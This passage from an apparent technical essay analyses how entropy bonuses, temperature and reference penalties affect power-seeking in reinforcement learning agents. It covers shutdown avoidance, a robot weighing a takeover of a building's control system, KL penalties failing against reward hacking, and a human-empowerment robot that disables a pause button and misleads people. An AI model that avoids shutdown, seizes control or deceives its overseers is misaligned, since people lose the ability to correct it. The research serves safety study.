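Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favor going there. So either this is an easy fix for the danger, or a sophisticated agent would notice that the states are all much the same and value them alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide to its behavior.

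A defender of the theorems could say that we should count only differences that are likely to matter for an agent's goals, and that useful agents will have goals about the outside world. Dreamland then counts as roughly one outcome and the outside world as many. This restores the conclusion about shutdown, but only by assuming something about the agent's goals, and Thorstad's main complaint is that such assumptions have to be argued for.

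A maximum entropy agent could be drawn to Dreamland even if it knew that every state there was worth the same, because the entropy bonus rewards choosing randomly among equally good options. The earlier shutdown example showed this effect on a small scale. Giving the switched-off agent four actions that did nothing canceled a preference for running that had been worth 13.9 units of reward. Thorstad's fix therefore reduces the pressure that comes from an entropy bonus, whether or not it reduces the pressure that comes from reward.

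### From keeping options to taking control

Even if agents do tend to keep their options open, they may not try to take control of anything. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls the move from one claim to the other premise shifting, because the theorems are about avoiding shutdown and preserving options, not taking power on a catastrophic scale. Turner and colleagues conjecture the missing step, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

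Tarsney's results support part of that step. Suppose one position lets an agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that another position does, and also improve on each of them in every direction. Any agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes then strictly prefers the first position and would give something up or take some risk to get there. Money, energy and computing power come close to giving an agent this advantage. Tarsney grants that one agent's power need not reduce another's. In a group of friends who are all too polite to object, each has complete power over the pizza order. But where agents want different things and don't defer to one another, they at least partly compete for power.

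Thorstad's 2024 paper adds that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand or care why they shouldn't. This objection applies less to Turner and Tadepalli's version, which covers any decision rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, however sophisticated the reasoning behind those utilities. But their version does not cover an agent that refuses to use certain means regardless of the result. Tarsney suggests that an observer who knows nothing about an agent should consider an aversion to seeking power no more likely than an attraction to it, so the overall tendency to seek power would probably remain. This reasoning may not apply when designers have trained an agent to have the aversion, because an observer who knows about the training has some evidence of what the agent is like.

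Tarsney points out that one can't always tell which of two positions is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the remaining nine at 8.3% each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome does better in the first position, where it is certain to succeed, than in the second, where its chance is 92%. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance of getting it is 25% instead of 11%. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict what randomly generated agents will prefer.

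He answers that this matters less when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, because a position from which it can bring about almost anything is at least nearly as good as any other, whatever its goal. He expects the theorems to predict much less in a world of many agents with comparable strength, where grabbing power is risky and closes off other good options. For an agent that wants only one outcome, an entropy bonus adds little to the appeal of absolute power, just as it added little to the appeal of the control room with ten levers.

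### Whether trained agents pursue their reward

Turner and Tadepalli add a caveat from Turner's other work. The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, but in training, reward is a signal used to update a neural network. The trained network won't necessarily try to obtain reward, especially in situations unlike those in training.

They reply, in what they call speculation, that different reward functions would still train different goals into an agent, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would alter their priorities. The training process would then be retargetable, even if no agent cared about reward itself. They also expect better algorithms to be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, does not learn to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge under any of the reward functions they consider, so changing the reward cannot redirect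 it to other rooms. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far more thoroughly, probably can be redirected. On this view, agents have seemed harmless partly because they could not yet learn the long sequences of actions needed to seek power.

The caveat also applies to the entropy bonus. The soft value describes what the training objective favors, but a network trained on that objective may learn only the habits that earned the bonus, without a general preference for having many good actions. The two-legged robot that kept doing the splits after its bonus had faded may have learned such a habit.

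## When a higher temperature adds or removes power-seeking

The power-seeking theorems are about how many goals lead to power-seeking, but a designer deploys one agent with one goal. For a fixed goal, a short calculation shows how temperature affects power-seeking. In this example, a robot has to deliver parcels in a building. It can work with the access it already has, or first take over the building's control system, which would let it bring about many more outcomes. Each action has only one possible result, and future rewards are not discounted.

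### Returns and numbers of plans

In this setting a maximum entropy agent takes each complete plan with probability proportional to exp(return/α). If the takeover offers N₁ equally good plans with return R₁, and modest work offers N₂ plans with return R₂, the odds of a takeover are

(N₁/N₂) × exp((R₁ − R₂)/α).

The table gives the chance of a takeover when the better-paid option returns 1.0 and the other 0.8.

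| Temperature α | Takeover pays less, ten plans against one | Takeover pays more, one plan against ten | Takeover pays more, ten plans against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 0 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 15.5% | 84.5% | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 78.6% | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 | 89.1% | 10.9% | 92.4% |
| No upper limit | 90.9% | 9.1% | 90.9% |

Here, a higher temperature α makes the takeover more likely if it has the lower reward and less likely if it has the higher reward, regardless of how many plans each option has. The numbers of plans determine the value that the takeover's probability approaches as α rises. In the last column, raising α reduces the chance of a takeover, but never below 90.9%.

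Tarsney's argument about near-absolute power implies that a takeover that let the robot bring about almost anything should earn at least about as much reward as modest work. If the robot has strong rivals, a takeover probably earns less than modest work, in which case a higher temperature pushes the robot toward takeover.

*A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (Rahme and Adams, 2019) derives the same weighting by treating plans like the configurations of a physical system, and its framework also covers plans that are not equally good. If Z is the sum of exp(return/α) over the plans in a branch, then the slope of log Z with respect to 1/α is the average return the agent earns in that branch. A small rise in temperature therefore makes the takeover more likely whenever its plans currently earn less on average than the modest ones.

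The option this average favors can change as the temperature rises. Suppose taking over the control system gives the agent one plan worth 1.0 and ninety-nine worth nothing, while modest work gives it ten plans worth 0.9 each. The chance of a takeover is 99.95% at α = 0.01. It falls to about 18% near α = 0.15, then climbs back to 81% at α = 1 because the agent barely avoids worthless plans at that temperature. In this example, a designer who kept raising the temperature for safety would eventually make a takeover more likely again.

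### What the reference policy already does

Under a reference penalty, probabilities replace the counts. If the reference policy follows a good takeover plan with probability p₁ and a good modest plan with probability p₂, the odds become

(p₁/p₂) × exp((R₁ − R₂)/α).

As α rises, the agent behaves more like the reference policy. In one example, the reference takes over 1% of the time and otherwise works modestly. If taking over gives 0.2 more reward than working modestly, the agent takes over 36% of the time at α = 0.05 and 2.7% of the time at α = 0.2. If taking over gives 0.2 less, the agent takes over no more than 1% of the time at any temperature. But a reference that took over ten times out of eleven would reproduce the first column of the table exactly.

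As at the fork between the corridor and the hall, the number of plans no longer matters by itself. Rahme and Adams reach a similar result by a different method. They subtract a fixed amount per step from the logarithm of each plan's weight, to keep the total weight finite when plans can be endlessly long. If every state has d actions and the amount is log d, each plan's weight includes its probability under uniformly random action as a factor, as it would with a uniform reference penalty.

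A low reference probability is weaker protection than it looks. The penalty for following a plan that the reference would follow with probability p is α log(1/p), which is only 13.8α for a one-in-a-million plan. At α = 0.05, the penalty is 0.69, which is enough to deter a takeover that yields 0.2 more reward but not one that yields 1 more.

### The cost of exact plans

Taking control of anything well defended probably requires a long sequence of precise actions, and a maximum entropy agent earns no entropy bonus during that sequence. The agent may still gain more than it loses if the sequence ends in a state with many options.

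Consider an agent with no task reward and a discount factor of 0.99. It can stay where four actions are equally good at every step, or follow an exact sequence of k steps to a place where ten actions are equally good forever. Staying is worth α log 4/(1 − γ) and the sequence is worth γᵏ α log 10/(1 − γ). The agent therefore prefers the sequence if

0.99ᵏ > log 4/log 10 ≈ 0.602,

which holds for sequences of up to 50 steps. The temperature has dropped out. It drops out of the odds too: the agent chooses a 20-step sequence with odds of about 4 × 10²¹ to one, whatever α is.

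The equations of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show why. Without reward, and without their extra payment for unpredictable results, dividing the soft value by α gives a quantity U = V/α that satisfies

U(s) = log Σ exp(γ E[U(s′)]),

and the policy depends only on U. An agent rewarded only for entropy has no temperature in any meaningful sense, since there is nothing to weigh the entropy against. It can also be very precise. When their simulated agents run low on energy, they head for food with almost no variation.

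When the agent also has a task reward, the temperature matters again, and here a higher temperature adds power-seeking. The 20-step sequence is worth 49.7α more than staying, so the agent would give up nearly 5 units of reward to carry it out at α = 0.1, but only about half a unit at α = 0.01.

The opposite happens if the sequence leads to a large reward but to no more than the usual four good actions. The agent then loses the entropy bonus for twenty steps and gains none later. The loss is 2.5 at α = 0.1 and 25 at α = 1, so at a high enough temperature the agent doesn't pursue the reward. If two of the four actions would work at every step, the loss is only half as large, and the temperature must be twice as high to deter the agent.

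Under a uniform reference penalty, an agent is still penalized for the exact steps but gains nothing from the larger set of options, so with no task reward it would have a reason to avoid the sequence.

### Soft optimization as a safety measure

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, considers limiting how hard an AI system optimizes when it acts. The idea rests on an intuition from Taylor and colleagues (2016) that reward hacking, or getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend, takes more optimization to discover than the desired behavior. In the terms used here, the hack is one exact plan with a higher return, and the desired behavior is many plans with a slightly lower return. A higher temperature helps in that case, which is shown in the middle column of the table. It helps much less if there are many easy hacks.

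According to the report, this is unlikely to be cost-effective, because weaker optimization restricts all of the agent's planning and execution. The same column shows that if the one exact plan worth 1.0 is a careful repair and the ten worth 0.8 are sloppy ones, an agent at α = 0.2 does the careful repair only 21% of the time. The temperature's effect depends on the plans' returns and how many plans there are, and neither shows which exact plans are harmful.

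Pitis asks whether lowering the temperature always increases actual reward. For an agent that solves its objective exactly, lowering it never reduces reward. Suppose the higher-temperature policy earned more reward than the lower-temperature one. It would have to have less entropy, or the lower-temperature agent would do better by switching to it. But then the higher-temperature agent, which values entropy more, would do better by switching to the lower-temperature policy, so its own policy could not have been optimal. For such agents, any safety gained by raising the temperature therefore comes with a loss of reward, except where rewards are tied.

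A reference penalty is more selective, since it can penalize familiar skills very little and unfamiliar plans heavily. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models with human judgments, most implementations use one as of 2026 to prevent over-optimization of the learned reward, which can produce nonsensical text.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that the penalty for departing from a reference policy no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the reference is a Bayesian model that predicts a trusted policy, rather than the trusted policy itself. The size of the penalty, α log(1/p), where p is the probability the reference gives an action, helps explain how this could happen. A person might never take a certain action, but a model that predicts the person from limited evidence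 will usually give it some probability. The penalty is then finite, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. Cohen and colleagues consider the systems of the time too weak to show the failure in full, but they found evidence in a fine-tuned language model that it is plausibly relevant in practice. They propose replacing the principle in their title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The other result concerns errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not mitigate such errors when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. For example, suppose that for every whole number k there is an output that the reference produces with probability 10⁻ᵏ and that the reward function overrates by k². Always producing that output incurs a KL penalty of α log 10ᵏ, or about 2.3αk. The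 penalty grows in proportion to k and the error in proportion to k², so at any temperature α the error exceeds the penalty once k is large enough. At α = 10 this happens from k = 24 upward. If the error grew only in proportion to k, a large enough α would keep the penalty above the error for every k.

### Softly maximizing human power

A designer could also change what the agent maximizes. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an agent that has no task of its own and tries to keep people powerful. (Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tried a simpler relative of this idea, with a simulated agent and a pet behind a fence.) The agent, which they call a robot, does not guess what a person wants. It considers a wide set of possible goals g and estimates the probability V(g) that the person would attain each one, given human error,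 habits and what other people do. The person's power, in bits, is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, with ζ > 1.

A person who can be certain of attaining any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. Because ζ is greater than 1, reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, which gives four goals a probability of 1/2 each, gives 0 bits.

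When there are several people, the robot's reward at each step is −(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η, where the sum runs over people. With ξ = 1, no amount of power given to one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options.

The robot then picks an action with probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β), where Q is the action's long-run value, which is always negative, and β works like 1/α. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite so that the robot explores and improves its model of the world, and because the metric may miss subtle aspects of power that full maximization could drive to terrible values. Their follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives a similar metric from axioms and describes β as a trade-off between actions that disempower people according to the metric and actions that only seem to empower them.

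The robot uses a softmax policy but receives no entropy bonus, so the randomness in its choices gives it no incentive to keep its own options open. In a small gridworld with β = 5, it fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the person's way in all five training runs, without information about where the person wanted to go.

A softer policy has a drawback here too, since it makes harmful actions more likely. With the gridworld's settings, if a person has 100 certain options, the odds are about 10¹¹ to one against the robot taking an action that would permanently leave only one. If the action would leave 50, the odds are only about 45 to one, so the robot would halve the person's options roughly once in 46 such choices. Heitzig and Potham discuss a robot that opens boxes of switches, some of which destroy the world. With a smaller β, the robot decides earlier that opening another box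 is too dangerous, because it expects to make mistakes, but it is also more likely to open the box by mistake. They suggest computing values with a small β and acting with a larger one. This is the reverse of the temperature decoupling gambit, in which the agent acts at the higher temperature.

Some of the unwanted behavior comes from the metric, and a softer policy would only make it less frequent. The boxes also contain switches with labels that only the robot can read. The robot keeps these switches because handing them over takes time and wouldn't help the person, and it ends up with more power than the person.

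This robot has a reason to keep running because people lose its help when it stops, whereas the agent in the shutdown example had a reason to keep running to preserve its own choices. Heitzig and Potham find that a fully maximizing robot usually leaves a pause button working and disables a button that would destroy it. In one of the follow-up's examples, the robot also disables the pause button once it expects the person to press it in more than about one step in eleven, so people who often want to stop the robot are the most likely to lose the ability to do so.

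The robot may also mislead people. In one game, two people each know what the other will do, and one attains their goal with probability 1 and the other with probability 1/3. If each wrongly expects the other to defect, both cooperate, and each succeeds with probability 3/4. The metric is higher for this more equal result, and at β = 5 the robot would choose to mislead them about 99% of the time.

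Heitzig and Potham call for independent red-teaming, and they worry that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate world model. An inaccurate model of human error, for example, could leave a person with much less power than their robot calculates. The robot limits the number of options it offers, because an error-prone person with too many options often picks the wrong one. If its model puts the odds of a person choosing the right option over any given wrong one at e³ to one, the robot offers about 19 options and calculates that the person has 2.4 bits of power. If the true odds are only e to one, the person picks the intended option 13% of the time and has −1.6 bits, less than with no choice.

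## Simulated agents rewarded only for entropy

An agent with no task reward shows what a preference for open options does by itself. Researchers have simulated several such agents, and some of them look for food, run from predators and keep their balance. Nearly all of this behavior arises because the agent has fewer options in some states, such as when it is against a wall, trapped or dead.

### Causal entropic forces

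Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, added an invented force to simulated mechanical systems. The force pushes a system toward positions from which it could follow a greater variety of paths over the next τ seconds. They measure that variety with path entropy,

S(x) = −Σ p(path|x) log p(path|x),

where the sum runs over all paths that could start at x (in their continuous version it is an integral). The force is the slope of S multiplied by a "causal path temperature", which works much like α, since raising it strengthens the pull toward states with many futures. But the variety comes from random jolts by a heat bath, so path entropy here counts chance, which the soft Bellman equation leaves out.

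Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. A particle in a box moved to the center. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and kept it upright, although the force acted only on the cart. They explain that the cart can move the pole to any other angle most easily when the pole starts upright. In the third system, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed another disc stuck inside. In the fourth, two discs in separate compartments lined up and pulled on both ends of a string together, which brought an object within reach. The last two simulations copy puzzles that biologists have given to chimpanzees, crows and elephants, and Wissner-Gross and Freer call the results tool use and social cooperation. Such behavior appeared only when the force was strong enough (for the cart, enough to lift the pole) and the time horizon τ was longer than the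 system's own movements, such as one swing of the pole.

The press immediately connected this with power. Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* reported the researchers' suggestion that intelligent behavior comes from an impulse to seize control of future events. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* said the theory explains how a world-dominating superintelligence might come about. In the simulations, the most any disc gained was access to one more disc.

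Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis argued in the New Yorker that the physics was made up, because real particles do not behave as if they looked ahead. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, replies that physicists often ask what would happen under a different law, and he thinks the paper itself is sober. But he agrees with Marcus and Davis's criticism of a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, which claimed that the company's software could earn money trading stocks without being told to. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, says he had published the paper's main relations a decade earlier for a simpler model.

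Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, points out a more serious problem, which is that the force should be zero by the paper's own definition. When each random step depends only on the present state, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. A random jolt with variance ν has an entropy of ½ log(2πν) + ½, which depends on the variance but not on where the system is. In these examples the variance is the same everywhere, so every starting point has the same path entropy. The gradient of path entropy is therefore zero, and so is the force.

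A particle hopping along a corridor of cells shows the difficulty. It hops left or right with equal probability, and when it hits the elastic wall at the end, it bounces back into the cell it came from. Even beside the wall, each hop has two equally likely results, so three hops give eight equally likely paths from any cell, and path entropy is the same everywhere. If the count instead excludes paths that hit the wall, only 3 of the 8 remain from the cell beside the wall, 6 from the next cell, 7 from the third and all 8 from the fourth. Path entropy then rises with distance from the wall, from 1.10 to 2.08 nats, and the force pushes the particle away from the wall.

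Kappen grants that absorbing walls could produce a force, but says the paper describes the collisions as elastic. But the derivation gives zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region. If the simulations treated walls the same way, the particle moved to the center for much the same reason that the agents described below avoid death.

He also notes that the entropies no longer add up this way if parts of the system are hidden. He says this might explain the tool and cooperation results, but not the particle or pole results. Path entropy also diverges as the time steps shrink to zero. One can instead use a KL divergence from some reference motion, but Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify a reference.

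### Four rooms with food

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues avoid Kappen's problem because the actions available to their agents vary from state to state. At each step, an agent receives a reward of α times the entropy of its own choice plus β times the unpredictability of the state that follows. The researchers call this the maximum occupancy principle, because the agent tries to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as it can. Unless they say otherwise, α is 1 and β is 0, so only the entropy of the agent's own choices is rewarded. In open space, where every state offers the same actions, the best policy is a random walk, as Kappen's argument would suggest. The policy departs from a random walk only where the available actions differ between states.

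The first world is a grid of 104 squares that form four rooms with openings between them. The agent can move in eight directions or stay still, but it can't choose to walk into a wall, so it has nine actions in the open, six beside a wall and four in a corner. It stores up to 100 units of energy and uses one per step. Each room has food in its far corner. Choosing at random among a corner's four actions gives the agent only 1.39 nats of entropy, compared with 2.20 in the middle of a room. It still goes to the corners to eat, because at zero energy it would have only one action left forever.

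The agent used its stored energy to travel through all four rooms, and it visited every square unless food provided little energy. A random walker starved before it had visited many squares.

The third agent in the comparison maximized survival. It received a reward of 1 for each step it was alive and, to break ties, a reward 100,000 times smaller for reaching food. To make it less predictable, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had it take random actions as often as it could while still living as long as the entropy agent, which was 45% of the time here. Even so, it spent most of its time around one food source.

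The two agents are matched fairly well for lifespan but less well for randomness. The survival agent acts at random equally often whether it is full or starving, so it can do this safely only near food, whereas the entropy agent can explore when it is safe and act precisely when it is hungry. The survival agent also gains nothing from seeing the other rooms, and the small extra reward draws it to food. A reward for visiting new squares might have sent it through the building as well. The experiment does show that the entropy agent treats food as a means, since it stores enough to travel and then leaves, while the survival agent stays beside its supply.

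In a variant, every action in one of the rooms moved the agent to a random neighboring square. A positive β attracted the agent to this room, and a larger β made the attraction stronger. Agents with a longer time horizon spent less time in the room because they could not reliably reach food from it.

### A mouse and a cat

The second world has a mouse, a cat and one food source. The mouse maximizes the entropy of its future actions and dies if it starves or the cat lands on its square. It has a small home that the cat can't enter, but the food is in the far corner of a larger area with an obstacle in the middle. The cat follows a fixed rule and is about 55 times as likely to move straight toward the mouse as straight away from it.

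The mouse often approached the cat, led it around the obstacle and reached the food while the cat was still behind. When the mouse had plenty of energy, it ran from the cat, but when it was close to starving, it risked being caught to get to the food.

The entropy mouse went around the obstacle clockwise about half the time. A mouse that maximized survival, with 6% random actions to match the entropy mouse's lifespan, made up to 90% of its rotations clockwise. The two directions must have been nearly equally good, since the entropy mouse used both and lived as long. The variety didn't help it survive against this cat, which never learns. A cat that could learn the mouse's habits might have caught the predictable mouse more often.

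Of these simulations, the one with the cat and mouse comes closest to showing an agent control another for its own ends. The mouse gets no reward for moving the cat, but does so because it would have no choices left if it died. Although the cat loses only a meal, the mouse is using influence as a means to an end, as in the arguments about instrumental power.

### A swinging pole and a four-legged robot

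Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also used a cart and pole. The cart can apply a strong or weak force in either direction or do nothing, and the agent dies if the pole leans more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of its track. The survival agent kept the pole nearly vertical, as far as possible from failure. The entropy agent swung it through a wide range of angles, which the researchers describe as dancing. The survival agent's movements were still much less varied after the researchers added random actions to make the two agents' lifespans match.

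Wissner-Gross and Freer's cart instead swung its pole up and held it there, because the upright position gives access to the most futures. The dancing cart needs to be able to recover, but it is rewarded for varying its actions at every step, which takes it away from the position with the most options. An agent that maximizes the entropy of its own actions therefore preserves enough options to keep choosing, but uses up some along the way rather than simply accumulating them.

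When the researchers made the forces on the right half of the track fail at random, an agent with β = 0 spent less time there as the failure rate rose. An agent with β = 1 spent the most time there at an intermediate failure rate. At some settings, this preference for noise shortened its life considerably.

They could compute the optimal policy numerically for these small worlds, so the behavior reflects the objective rather than an accident of training. For a simulated four-legged robot, they had to train a neural network, using soft actor-critic with every reward set to zero. An episode ended if the robot's body dropped too low or rose too high. The robot learned to stay up and walk around, and sometimes jumped or spun. Robots rewarded for staying alive, again with random actions added so that their lifespans matched those of the entropy-seeking robots, often stood almost still.

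The researchers then gave the robot a limited supply of energy and put food a short distance away. The robot walked directly to the food, then wandered off in all directions. It reached the food sooner than the robot that maximized survival, though this comparison left out one of the five trained survival robots, which often failed to reach the food.

### Empowerment and active inference in the same worlds

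In the four rooms, an agent that maximized its empowerment over five steps went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, it looked three steps ahead and kept the pole upright. The agent can reach many states from these positions, but it has no reason to visit them. Kiefer points out that causal entropic forcing is close to a version of empowerment in which the agent acts only at the first step, which fits the similar behavior of the two carts.

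Agents using active inference, the theory in which agents seek preferred states and reduce uncertainty, also behaved predictably. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under active inference is deterministic except for ties. They also show that, in a deterministic world with discounting, an active inference agent is equivalent to the survival agent, which gets a reward of 1 in every living state.

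Kiefer objects that these tests put active inference at a disadvantage, because the agents could see everything that mattered and the part of the theory that concerns uncertainty therefore had no effect. He adds that a fuller version of active inference also maximizes the entropy of the agent's policy, so the agent need not settle on a single course of action.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote answer part of this with a simulated agent that can see whether a food source is full only while standing on it. The agent lives on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners, eight steps apart. At each step, a full source has a 20% chance of becoming empty, and an empty one has the same chance of refilling. While the agent is away from a source, its belief (the probability it assigns to that source being full) drifts back toward 50%. By the time it has walked from one source to the other, it has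 almost no information about whether the second is full.

Computing the soft value over beliefs as well as positions and energy levels solves the entropy agent's problem. The agent wandered and switched between food sources when it had more than half of its 30 units of energy, and headed for food when it had less. Heading for food this early is reasonable in one respect, since even an agent already at an empty source with 15 units left has about a 3.5% chance of starving before the source refills.

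The active inference agent has a parameter d, which works like 1/α and controls how strictly the agent follows its objective. At d = 0.5, the agent explored most of the grid but survived for only 539 steps on average. At d = 10, it survived for 4,883 steps but spent 99.8% of its time at a single source. Raising d from 0.5 to 10 reduced the entropy of the agent's position from 2.7 nats to 0.7, equivalent to dividing its time equally among about 2 squares instead of 15.

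The most informative comparison is at d = 0.8, where the two agents had similar lifespans and similarly random policies.

| Measure | Entropy agent | Active inference, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent standing on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

The entropy agent therefore covers more ground over the same lifespan, but a cautious active inference agent lives much longer. The entropy agent tries to avoid death but accepts some risk in exchange for variety.

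Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say that the entropy agent achieves this with no parameter to tune, but it has a discount factor, and its behavior depends on which actions the designer lists in each state. The active inference agent's results also depend on the penalty they assigned to death, so varying d alone may not find the best balance such an agent could reach.

The comparison with empowerment is less informative. The empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, so when it was at one food source, it could not take the other into account. The researchers did not try looking ten steps ahead, which would have meant considering nearly ten million action sequences in each state instead of 3,125.

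### Why the agents avoid death

As in the shutdown example, these agents avoid death because it is worth zero and staying alive is worth more. In the four rooms, with γ = 0.99, having nine equally good actions at every step would be worth 2.20/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 220, so an agent could lose a lot by starving.

If the designer had instead listed nine ineffective actions for the dead agent, death would be worth the maximum of 220. Starvation would then be the best outcome under the same objective and in the same rooms, because walls and the need for food keep a living agent from choosing freely among nine actions at every step.

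For the four-legged robot, the result depends on the units of its eight motor commands. With each command between −1 and 1, the robot can earn up to 5.5 nats per step. If each command ranged from −0.4 to 0.4, the maximum would be 8 × log 0.8 ≈ −1.8 nats. Every step would then reduce its total reward, so the robot would do best to fall over immediately.

So the agents show fairly detailed food-seeking and danger-avoiding behavior without a task reward, but this behavior depends on how the designers set up the actions and the end state.

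### A pet behind a fence

In the last of these worlds, nothing can die. An agent and its pet live on a 5 × 5 grid with a fence down the middle column. The agent can walk through the fence even when it is closed, but the pet can't. A lever in one corner opens or closes the fence. The pet moves at random among the squares it can reach.

With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time. The lever is useful to this agent only because it adds a fifth action in a corner that otherwise offers four, so the agent pulls it now and then, regardless of the effect on the fence. As β rose, the fence stayed open longer, and at β = 1 it was nearly always open. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, since the agent gives up some of its own freedom of action to let the pet roam.

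The pet's moves have an average entropy of 1.95 nats when it has the whole grid and 1.67 nats when it is confined to two columns. At β = 1, an open fence therefore adds 0.28 to the agent's reward at every step. Leaving the lever alone reduces the reward by at most log 5 − log 4 = 0.22, and only when the agent is standing in that corner.

However, the agent is rewarded for the pet's unpredictability, not for anything the pet might want. It would get the same reward for a machine that moved at random, and none for a pet that used its freedom to walk straight to a favorite spot and sleep there. A goal-based measure of power, like the one Heitzig and Potham propose for people, would count the pet's ability to go where it likes.

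The sign of β matters even more. With β = −1, which approximates empowerment in some worlds, unpredictable events reduce the agent's reward. The paper does not test this case, but by the same arithmetic a closed fence would be worth 0.28 more per step than an open one, so the agent would keep the pet shut in.

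## Control tasks where the entropy bonus competes with reward

The agents in the four rooms and on the cart had no task reward. When an agent does have a task, the entropy bonus can favor states where it can act freely over states where precise actions earn a reward. Zhang and colleagues study this conflict with a small example, a theorem and six simulated control tasks. Where the bonus does harm, it draws the agent to states where its actions hardly affect the result, so the agent loses control.

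### A precise state and an indifferent one

In the example, an agent makes two choices, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other gives −20. In the bad state, every second number gives −1. A reward maximizer picks a negative number, then a number near zero, and earns 1.

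With α = 1, the soft values of the two states are

V(good) = log(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) ≈ −0.609

V(bad) = log(2 × e⁻¹) ≈ −0.307.

Multiplying by γ = 0.99 gives −0.603 and −0.304 for the two sides of the first choice. The good state offers 2 more in reward, but the bad state lets the agent use a range of actions ten times as wide, which adds log 10 = 2.30 in entropy bonus. The bad state therefore has the higher value by 0.30. A uniform reference penalty produces the same gap, because the two states have action spaces of the same size and equally long futures.

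An exact softmax policy would go to the bad state 57% of the time, but soft actor-critic went there almost always. It represents its policy as a bell curve squashed into the allowed range. To stay safely inside the rewarded tenth of that range, the curve has to be narrower than the tenth itself, which lowers its entropy further. For the policies the algorithm learned, Zhang and colleagues report the two values as −1.70 and −0.49. The means and widths they list imply about −1.19 and −0.31, a smaller gap in the same direction. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves its policy in small steps, had no entropy bonus here and learned to pick the good side.

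The agent can bring about only one outcome in the bad state but two in the good state, so its one-step empowerment is zero in the bad state and log 2 in the good one. If each outcome had an independent random reward, POWER would be 1/2 in the bad state and 2/3 in the good one. The entropy bonus leads the agent to the state with less power by either measure. This happens for the same reason that N_eff was highest in the waiting room with ten equally comfortable chairs.

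The agent has less reward to lose by choosing the bad state as the temperature α falls. With these rewards, it prefers the good state once α is below 0.87. At α = 0.2, it would prefer the bad state only if that state's reward were above 0.54, so it could lose at most 0.46 by going there. Zhang and colleagues prove that at every temperature above zero, some reward for the bad state would still make the agent prefer it.

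### Adding traps to any problem

The paper proves that one can add traps of this kind to any problem with continuous actions without changing what a reward maximizer does. The construction, called an entropic bifurcation extension, starts from a state s and any policy π, however bad, that the trap's builder wants the maximum entropy agent to follow there.

1. A softmax agent follows π exactly if its action values are Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s). These values leave V(s) as it was, so the agent's choices in earlier states don't change.

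2. The builder inserts a new state between s and each next state s′. In the new state, actions in an interval of width w₁ continue to s′, and actions in another interval of width w₂ end the task with some final reward. If continuing is worth Q₁ and ending is worth Q₂, the soft value of the new state is α log(w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α)).

3. By adjusting the widths and the final reward, the builder can give the new state any soft value, including the one that the first step requires.

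4. The detour delays s′ by one step, so the builder adds a reward of (1 − γ)V(s′) for continuing, where V(s′) is now the ordinary value. To a reward maximizer the new state is then worth (1 − γ)V(s′) + γV(s′) = V(s′), provided that ending the task isn't worth more. Its choice at s stays the same.

The construction can only distinguish between actions that lead to different next states, because actions with the same next state pass through the same trap. Repeating the construction at every state can make the maximum entropy policy earn as little as the worst policy in the original problem, without changing the best achievable reward. More training would not help, because this policy is the exact optimum of the maximum entropy objective.

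The theorem doesn't establish how often such traps occur in practice, and a severe one requires the agent to act with extreme precision. Suppose α = 0.1 and the agent chooses between a state worth 1 and a state worth 0. To reverse its preference, the builder must restrict the better side to less than e⁻¹⁰ of the action range, or about one part in 22,000. Few single actions require that much precision, but a sequence of actions can. A quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, needs forty rotor settings over ten time steps. If each setting has to stay within 78% of its range, the combined restriction is about as severe, ignoring discounting. The entropy bonus is therefore most likely to mislead the agent during long maneuvers on machines with many motors.

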